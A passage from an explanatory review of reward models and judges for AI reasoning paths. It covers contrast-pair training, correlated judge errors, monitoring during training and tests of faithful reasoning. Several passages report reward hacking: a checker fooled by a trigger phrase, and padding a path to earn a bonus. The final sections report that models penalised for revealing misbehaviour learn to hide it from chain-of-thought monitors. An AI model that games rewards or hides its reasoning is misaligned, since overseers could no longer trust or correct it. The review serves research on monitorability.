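| Plain against fluent | c − f | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Pairs that set a plain correct path against a fluent wrong one best distinguish a reward model that scores correctness from one that scores fluency, because the loss on these pairs stays high unless correctness counts for more than fluency. But if the plain path were preferred in every pair, the reward model could learn to reward plainness, so the training data should also include pairs in which a fluent correct path is preferred to a plain wrong one.

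Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, create contrast pairs with a language model. Their method, Crome, rewrites a response to improve or worsen one quality, such as factual accuracy, while changing as little else as possible. It also attaches pairs of responses to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, because neither answers it. If the scores of a tied pair differ by Δ, the loss is

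$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training pushes the scores together. The developer does not have to know in advance which features of style the reward model might exploit.

Crome reached 87.8% on RewardBench with a 9-billion-parameter model that compares responses directly. Ordinary training reached 81.2%, and RRM, which also adds artificial comparisons, reached 82.5%. On the reasoning questions, Crome scored 94.4% and RRM 87.3%. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording or irrelevant addition that it had not seen in training, but these changes still lowered its accuracy by about a fifth, only slightly less than they lowered RRM's. On the hardest chat comparisons, RRM did better in three of six tests.

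Even with the tied pairs, a reward model could learn to ignore style when neither response fits the question but still reward it when both do.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, plant errors in chains of formal logic. They first use a symbolic prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, to confirm that a chain is valid. They then alter one step, check that it no longer follows from the earlier ones, and recompute the later steps as if it were true. Finally, they translate the valid and corrupted chains into ordinary language, using the same names and background for both. A corrupted chain resembles the path that misreads 1908 as 1918, where everything after the false date would be valid if the date were right.

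Process reward models trained on these pairs were better at picking the best of eight solutions. Average accuracy on seven logic tests rose from 52.8% to 59.1% for a Llama model and from 56.7% to 61.5% for a Qwen model. The best reward models trained on other data scored only slightly lower, at 57.5% and 61.0%. The training also helped the Llama model find errors in mathematics, but its average score was still low, rising from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their error templates may not cover the mistakes that models make in open-ended reasoning.

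Their pairs match the two paths in style, as in the middle row of the table. Crome's rewrites are also meant to keep style constant. Neither method deliberately trains on pairs of a plainly written correct path and a fluent wrong one, although the hard comparisons in RM-Bench show how to construct such pairs.

### Testing each dimension before use

Developers can test whether a reward model represents a quality before they rely on its score. In the benchmark MRMBench, Huo and colleagues train classifiers on reward models' internal representations for six tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. No reward model ranked high on all six. In the harder version, the classifier for RM-Mistral-7B got 79.3% of harmlessness labels right but only 28.2% for correctness and 21.4% for coherence, both below the 33% expected from choosing among the three labels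 at random.

For five of the 16 models in the main results, the classifier scored exactly 90.9% on the easier complexity task, probably by giving every response the more common label.

Huo and colleagues also tested whether MRMBench results predict how well a reward model trains a policy. They built ten reward models from two language models and five amounts of preference data, then used each to train the same policy. On every dimension, the correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. This is encouraging, but more preference data could improve both measures without one causing the other. Win rates also measure preference, so the result does not show that MRMBench accuracy predicts more accurate answers.

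The representations can also help during training. Huo and colleagues discarded responses whose representations were far from every group of labelled examples, treating their rewards as unreliable. The policy's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% when they kept all the responses and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random.

A classifier can show that a model's representation contains information about correctness, but the model could still base its score mostly on style. A developer using DRM would therefore also need to test the scores themselves, by checking whether each one falls when they add a false step to a path and stays steady when they change only the wording.

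### Why more scores can repeat the same error

Adding dimensions or judges helps less if they share a bias. Suppose several judges share the fluency error from the earlier selection example, and each adds a random error of its own. Quality and the random errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the shared error has one of 0.8. Averaging the judges reduces the random errors but leaves the shared error untouched. If a developer picks the best of 20 paths by the average score, the chosen path's leads, in standard deviations, are:

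| Number of judges | Lead in quality | Lead in shared fluency error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.13 |

Using more judges reduces the random noise in the scores, so the selected paths are better but also have a larger fluency error. The same would happen if DRM's relevance and coherence scores both rose with fluent wording.

Language-model judges do share many errors. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

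$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were worth only 3.51 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even lower ceiling of 2.3–3.1, with negligible benefit beyond five judges.

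Using different models as judges makes their errors somewhat less correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, judges that differed only in their training seed (the starting point for random choices in training) had error correlations of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when the judges shared a prompt. Stronger judges were less biased towards padded responses, but still somewhat biased.

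Ensembles of reward models have the same limit. In Zhang and colleagues' RewardBench tests for SMORM, combining three reward models raised average accuracy from 68.2% to 71.0% with the larger training set. On the hardest chat comparisons, however, accuracy fell from 38.0% to 37.5%. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models tended to prefer the wrong response, and combining them could not correct a mistake they shared. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it.

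Asking one judge to consider more criteria can have a similar drawback. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, trained one judge to cover many principles and another to solve the problem before comparing the responses. Covering more principles raised accuracy on preference questions from 68.2% to 69.3% but lowered it on questions with objectively correct answers from 72.2% to 70.2%. Solving the problem first lowered preference accuracy to 65.9% and raised correctness accuracy to 72.8%.

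In one chemistry example, a response contained the false claim that magnesium would displace potassium from a compound. A judge with many principles preferred this response because it discussed all the options and gave more detail, while a judge that solved the problem first found the error. The extra principles did not help because more than one of them favoured detail. Solving the problem provided new evidence, which is why an answer check or a calculator can add more than another judge of the prose.

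### Watching each score during training

Even a well-tested reward model needs monitoring while the policy trains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies of training with automatic checks, concludes that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes training a model on arithmetic problems with a checker that wrongly accepts answers containing a chosen phrase. When the phrase was "to the result", which the model already used often, the model began using it at every addition step and the reward levelled off. When the phrase was "Let me verify", which was rarer and correlated with lower rewards, the model learned to answer correctly without it. A developer who knew only the checker's overall error rate could not have predicted this difference.

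Developers therefore need to compare each score with measurements the policy is not trained on. In this invented run, a policy trains on DRM's scores. Every 100 steps, the developer tests it on 500 held-out questions with known answers and asks reviewers to examine 100 reasoning paths that ended in correct answers.

| Training step | Coherence | Relevance | Held-out accuracy | Correct answers with a faulty step |
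|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 62% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 66% | 18% |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 68% | 19% |
| 300 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 65% | 26% |
| 400 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 59% | 33% |

Coherence keeps rising, but after step 200 accuracy falls and faulty reasoning steps become more common. The developer should stop and return to the version from step 200. At step 300, the case for stopping is still uncertain because accuracy has fallen by three points, about one standard error with 500 questions. By step 400, it has fallen by nine points, about three standard errors. A larger test set would reveal the problem sooner. The high-scoring wrong paths from step 400 would make good contrast pairs for retraining the judge.

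Developers have to record the raw scores to see this pattern. DRM normalises each dimension within a group, so the average normalised score is always zero, however much the policy's writing changes. Confidence is calculated from the policy's own probabilities, so it can rise because the policy has become more certain, even if its text is the same. Scoring the text with a frozen copy of the original policy would separate this effect from changes in the text.

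Held-out accuracy does not reveal flawed reasoning behind a correct answer, so the run also includes human checks. Reviewers should not know a path's score or the training step it came from, and converting all the paths to the same plain format would reduce the influence of style. Reviewers also need enough time to check the reasoning steps. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and models had more difficulty detecting missing premises than contradictions or invented facts. A reviewer who looks only for false statements could therefore miss unverified conditions, the most common flaw that Mang and colleagues found.

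A developer who uses held-out accuracy to choose when to stop training also needs a separate set of questions to measure the final result. If the developer tries many checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest held-out accuracy, that accuracy will tend to be too high by chance.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

An essay or a piece of advice has no answer key, so developers can't measure held-out accuracy. They can still check parts of a response. A program can count words, an annotator can compare a quotation with its source, and a calculator can check the arithmetic in a budget.

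This may explain some of the improvement in creative writing that Wang and colleagues found when they used their judges to train policies. The policy trained with the judge that had learned from both reasons and verdicts scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge. They suggest that the better judge was more sensitive to requirements such as word limits and required elements. That judge's rationale consistency on a separate set of creative-writing examples was only 0.25, barely above the 0.24 before training, so its reasons still failed to match most of those that people gave.

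Developers can also monitor accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics, while they train a policy to give advice. A sharp fall would be a warning, but steady accuracy would not show that the advice was sound. Experts would still have to check the advice's factual claims and look for missing considerations, without seeing the judge's scores. If the remaining disagreement is about taste, such as whether a story should end happily, there is no correct answer, so the developer has to decide whose preferences the policy should learn.

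## Does a high-scoring path show how the model reached its answer?

A reasoning path can be valid, relevant and coherent even if it didn't produce the answer. Suppose a user asks whether the town's museum or library opened first, and the policy already learned from its training data that the museum did. The policy reads the user's document, copies both dates correctly, compares them and answers "museum". The path deserves a high score, but it doesn't explain the answer if the policy would have answered "museum" whatever dates it wrote.

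Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. A language model writes its answer after the path, so the path can influence the answer, but the model can also rely on the question alone or on what it learned in training. Faithful reasoning can be wrong. If the policy misreads 1908 as 1918 and answers "library" for that reason, a faithful path shows that misreading.

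### Testing whether the answer depends on the path

Researchers can't tell from the text alone whether a path is faithful, so they change the path and watch what happens to the answer. There are three common tests:

- Cut the path short and ask for the answer immediately. If the answer is the same after 10% of the path as after all of it, the rest probably didn't determine it.
- Alter a step. If the path now dates the museum to 1918 and the model still answers "museum", the answer didn't depend on that date.
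- Compare the answer's probability with and without the path. If the two are equal, the path made no difference to the model's confidence.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, altered whole paths. They had GPT-4 rewrite questions, for example by replacing Vulcan with Neptune in "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" They then gave a model the original question with the path for the rewritten one. A model that follows the path should answer the original question wrongly. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time.

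But a model can be right to ignore an altered path. On GSM8K, the altered paths lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56 points and GPT-4's by only 21. Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 often treated the altered steps as mistakes and went on to reason correctly. They acknowledge that their test doesn't reveal a model's internal reasoning process.

### How often is the answer settled at the start?

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, cut each path at 11 points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point, they asked the model for a final answer several times and recorded the share of answers that matched the one given after the full path. They called confidence "progressive" if this share rose along the path and "premature" if it was high from the start. They measured how consistently the share rose with Spearman's ρ,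 and counted a path as premature if ρ was below 0.4.

This rule can misclassify paths. If confidence rises steadily from 0.90 to 0.99, ρ is 1 and the path counts as progressive, although the answer was nearly settled at the start. The opposite mistake is likely in their experiments on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, because they measured agreement with the known answer instead of the model's own. A path that never gets near the known answer can have a low ρ and count as premature, even if the model was never confident.

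On Countdown, the share of premature paths varied widely between trained versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model. In one test of 100 paths, 71 were premature. An automated audit found flaws in 41% of the premature paths and 14% of the other 29. In a version that solved 98% of its puzzles, about a quarter of the paths were premature.

Gai and colleagues also tested two 32-billion-parameter models on four sets of questions. The language model o3-mini split each path into statements and checked whether each matched the question and followed from earlier statements. The table gives the average number of flaws per path.

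| Questions | Premature | Progressive |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (long narratives) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large only on CSQA. It remains when only correct answers are counted, with the audit finding flaws in 10.0% of premature paths and 4.8% of progressive paths on CSQA, and in 71.4% and 56.8% on GPQA. Premature confidence is therefore a sign of flawed reasoning, but a weak one on most of these questions.

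The most common flaw was an answer that contradicted the path. Asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing, a model wrote that murder probably causes people to go to jail, then chose "go to jail". Another of Gai and colleagues' examples is less convincing. The question was which idea James might not like, given that he thinks of criminal justice as a computer program. The model wrote that he would favour a "control model" and answered "manual". They count this as a contradiction, but the path and the answer seem to agree, because an idea that James favours is a poor answer to a question about what he dislikes.

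Early confidence can also be justified. Before any reinforcement learning, larger models more often had high early confidence on chemistry questions, perhaps because they could answer more of them correctly without working through a path. Their paths could still explain well why an answer is right, even if the models could have reached it without them.

### Rewarding confidence that the reasoning earns

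To discourage premature confidence, Gai and colleagues added a term to GRPO. They cut each path at six points and measured c, the share of answers that matched the known correct one. They then calculated

$$P = \eta\,(0.5c_0 + 0.3c_{20} + 0.1c_{40} - 0.1c_{60} - 0.3c_{80} - 0.5c_{100})$$

and subtracted P from the response's advantage. The subscripts are percentages of the path's length, and η sets the strength of the term. If c rises evenly from 0 to 1 and η is 1, P is −0.70, which adds 0.70 to the advantage.

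If c is 1 throughout, P is zero, so the path receives no bonus but is not penalised. The method also does not specifically reward gradual reasoning, because a sudden jump in c from 0 to 1 between the 40% and 60% points earns 0.90. A path that reaches the answer by the 20% point earns only 0.50, so a policy could raise its reward by padding the beginning of the path.

On hard Countdown puzzles, accuracy was 61.1% with the new term and 19.1% with ordinary GRPO. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning was 9.2% with the term and 23.5% without it. When the researchers applied the term only to correct responses, accuracy rose by 24 points instead of 42. Much of the full gain therefore seems to come from giving wrong responses credit for approaching the right answer.

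Gains were smaller on other tasks. Accuracy rose by 2.9 to 5.8 points for three models on science questions, and from 32.2% to 35.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics. For the smallest model tested on science questions, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 58.3% to 43.4%. The reward did not use the auditor's judgements, so the policy was not trained to score well on them.

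Gai and colleagues also tested faithfulness more directly by adding misleading hints to mathematics questions. The share of paths that mentioned the hint rose from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME problems and from 5.4% to 8.2% on a harder version of GSM8K, but most paths still didn't mention it. They detected mentions by searching for patterns in the wording, so the test measured whether a path disclosed the hint, not how strongly the hint affected the answer.

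He, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, compare the correct answer's probability with and without the path. For a correct answer a* with T tokens, their method, DRER, calculates

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(a_t^* \mid \text{question, path}, a_{<t}^*) - \log \pi(a_t^* \mid \text{question}, a_{<t}^*)\right]$$

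and adds a multiple of tanh(Δ) to the reward for correctness and format. The tanh function keeps this quality score between −1 and 1. If the path raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.40 to 0.80, Δ is 0.69 and the score is 0.60. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 scores only 0.05.

He and colleagues checked this measure on 500 GSM8K problems. When the model was wrong without a path but right with one, Δ averaged 2.46, or a roughly twelvefold rise in probability per token. When the model was right either way, the gain was marginal.

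In the DRER training experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 13% to 60% on LogicTree, the researchers' own set of deduction puzzles. The whole rise can't be attributed to the quality score, because the model also trained on LogicTree questions with a correctness reward. DRER also reduces the advantage of unusually short or long responses, which may have contributed.

A path can raise the correct answer's probability without being valid. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid step. *PACR* (2025) measures the correct answer's probability after every step and rewards increases. This gives more detailed feedback, but it can still reward an invalid step.

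### What DRM's confidence score leaves out

DRM calculates confidence only after the path, so the score can't distinguish confidence that the reasoning earned from confidence the policy already had. In this invented example, the policy initially expects the answer "library":

| Answer | Probability before the path | Probability after the path | DRM's answer term | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
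| Library | 0.90 | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Museum | 0.10 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 2.25 |

DRM's answer term is slightly higher for "library", while the gain is much higher for "museum", the answer that the reasoning made likely. The choice between the two measures matters less when two paths end in the same answer, because the answer's initial probability is the same for both and subtracting it doesn't change their order.

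Using the gain instead would still not make DRM's score a test of whether the answer is correct. If the policy had initially favoured "museum", the misread date could have produced an equally large gain for "library". Gai and He avoid this problem by measuring the probability of the known correct answer, but DRM's offline scoring doesn't require a known answer. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) uses a method closer to DRM's. It scores a solution by the average probability of its final-answer tokens, then uses confidence and correctness together for DPO. This score also doesn't show how confident the model was before it reasoned.

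### Comparing confidence with the written support

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, reward answers whose confidence matches the support in the path. They illustrate the problem with a multiple-choice question on which a model correctly chose "swallow" with near-perfect confidence, but claimed in its reasoning that bats lay eggs. Their reward is

$$R = A(1 + \lambda T) - \gamma(1-A)C - \beta\max(C-Q,0).$$

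A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. C is the probability of the chosen option after the path, and Q is a judge's rating from 0 to 1 of how well the path supports that option. The judge receives background knowledge but not the known answer. The Greek letters are weights. T is higher when C and Q are both high and close together. If C is 0.98 and Q is 0.40, the last term subtracts 0.58β even if the answer is correct.

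Xiong and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Compared with GRPO on correctness alone, CoRA reduced the average gap between confidence and support in all nine combinations of model and question set. CoRA's accuracy was higher in five combinations and lower in four, by at most 3.4 points.

The gap can shrink because the path has become more convincing, even if the answer is no more reliable. On medical questions, the support rating for Gemma 2 9B was 94.5% with CoRA and 82.6% with ordinary GRPO, and the gap was 6.0 points instead of 16.9. Accuracy barely differed, at 55.6% with CoRA and 54.6% with GRPO. Given the rating and the gap, the model's average confidence with CoRA must have been at least 88%. CoRA had therefore trained the model to write paths that the judge rated as supportive, without lowering its confidence to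 match its accuracy.

A different judge from the one used in training gave these ratings, so the improvement isn't specific to the training judge. But the two judges may both rate similar kinds of persuasive text highly. Xiong and colleagues caution that a path can appear to support an answer without reflecting the model's decision process.

### What does DPO change?

Paul and colleagues made an early attempt to use DPO for faithful reasoning. Their system, FRODO, has one small model that writes a path and another that reads it and answers. DPO trains the writer to prefer correct paths to irrelevant ones and to paths that lead to a different answer. Separate losses train the answering model to give the correct answer after a correct path and a different answer after an altered one.

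In the version of FRODO with 770 million parameters per model, removing DPO lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points on four sets of questions. Paul and colleagues also measured how much answers depended on the path by altering the path and recording the drop in accuracy. For a 3-billion-parameter version on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the drop was 39.9 points with FRODO, 34.6 without the loss that teaches the model to follow altered paths, and 32.2 with ordinary supervised training. This test didn't include a version without DPO, so the experiment shows that DPO helped accuracy but doesn't show whether it made answers more faithful.

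DRM's DPO training uses a single policy for both the path R and the answer A. The log-probability of a response to question x splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi(R,A\mid x) = \log \pi(R\mid x) + \log \pi(A\mid x,R)$$

DPO can widen the margin between a chosen and a rejected response just by making the high-scoring reasoning path more likely. The loss doesn't require the answer to change when the path changes, so the policy could learn to write better paths without its answers depending on them any more than before.

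The experiments on premature confidence, CoRA and DRER all used reinforcement learning with known answers. They show that rewarding properties of the path can change how the path relates to the answer, but they don't show what happens when a model is trained with DPO on DRM's quality scores. FRODO uses DPO, but its answering model is trained with extra losses that DRM doesn't use.

Paul and colleagues give one reason for concern about preference training. On GSM8K, altering the reasoning paths lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy by 27.5 points but its chat version's by only 1.4. The chat version had learned from human preferences, but it also had other training, so the cause is unclear. ChatGPT had also learned from human preferences, yet its accuracy fell by 57.8 points in the same test.

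### Should training reward the written reasoning at all?

Those who favour rewarding the path want sounder reasoning and explanations that people can follow. *ReFIne* (2025), for example, rewards correct answers, clearly marked sections, references to earlier sections and a stated confidence that matches the model's accuracy. Such paths may be easier to check. But *ReFIne* treats references between sections as a sign of faithfulness, and a model can write "as derived above" even when the derivation did not determine its answer.

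Leaving the path out of the reward can also make the path uninformative. During Countdown training, some of Gai and colleagues' models stopped writing out their reasoning and gave only the final equation. When the researchers asked one such model to explain its thinking on 100 puzzles, it solved 59, and the audit found 169 flaws in its paths. A normally trained model that still wrote out its reasoning solved 98, and the audit found two flaws in its paths.

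The opposing view is that rewarding written reasoning encourages the model to make it look good, which can make it less informative about the model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls the chance to monitor models' reasoning "new and fragile". Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can reveal far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone.

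A high-scoring path may not show how the model reached its answer, even if the judge avoids fluency bias and correctly identifies bad reasoning. The policy can earn a higher reward by leaving the bad reasoning out of the text while still acting on it. Researchers have found that models penalised for revealing misbehaviour in their reasoning can learn to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

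OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September 2026, recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. DRM's GRPO experiments would go against this advice because the judges read the reasoning path. Its offline DPO training falls outside the guidelines, but the judges' scores still determine which paths the policy learns to imitate.

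OpenAI had earlier broken its own rule by accident, giving graders access to the reasoning in some training runs for recent models. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* calls direct grading of the reasoning one of the clearest risks to monitorability, but presents evidence that these runs did not damage it. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. This suggests that reasoning can remain informative after some exposure to graders. It is weaker evidence about DRM, where training mainly rewards the path's quality.

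The two sides may disagree less about rewards that don't require a grader to read the path. DRER and the method from Gai and colleagues reward the path's effect on the answer, whereas DRM and CoRA use a judge's opinion of the text. Gai and colleagues' model mentioned misleading hints more often after training, so optimising the path doesn't always reduce disclosure. But their reward can still favour padding, and they tested only one kind of disclosure.

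Developers can also track whether the reasoning remains useful to a monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate a path's legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Legibility and coverage ratings are easy to collect, but a model whose answer is already fixed can still write a clear and complete path to it, so high ratings don't replace tests that cut or alter the path.
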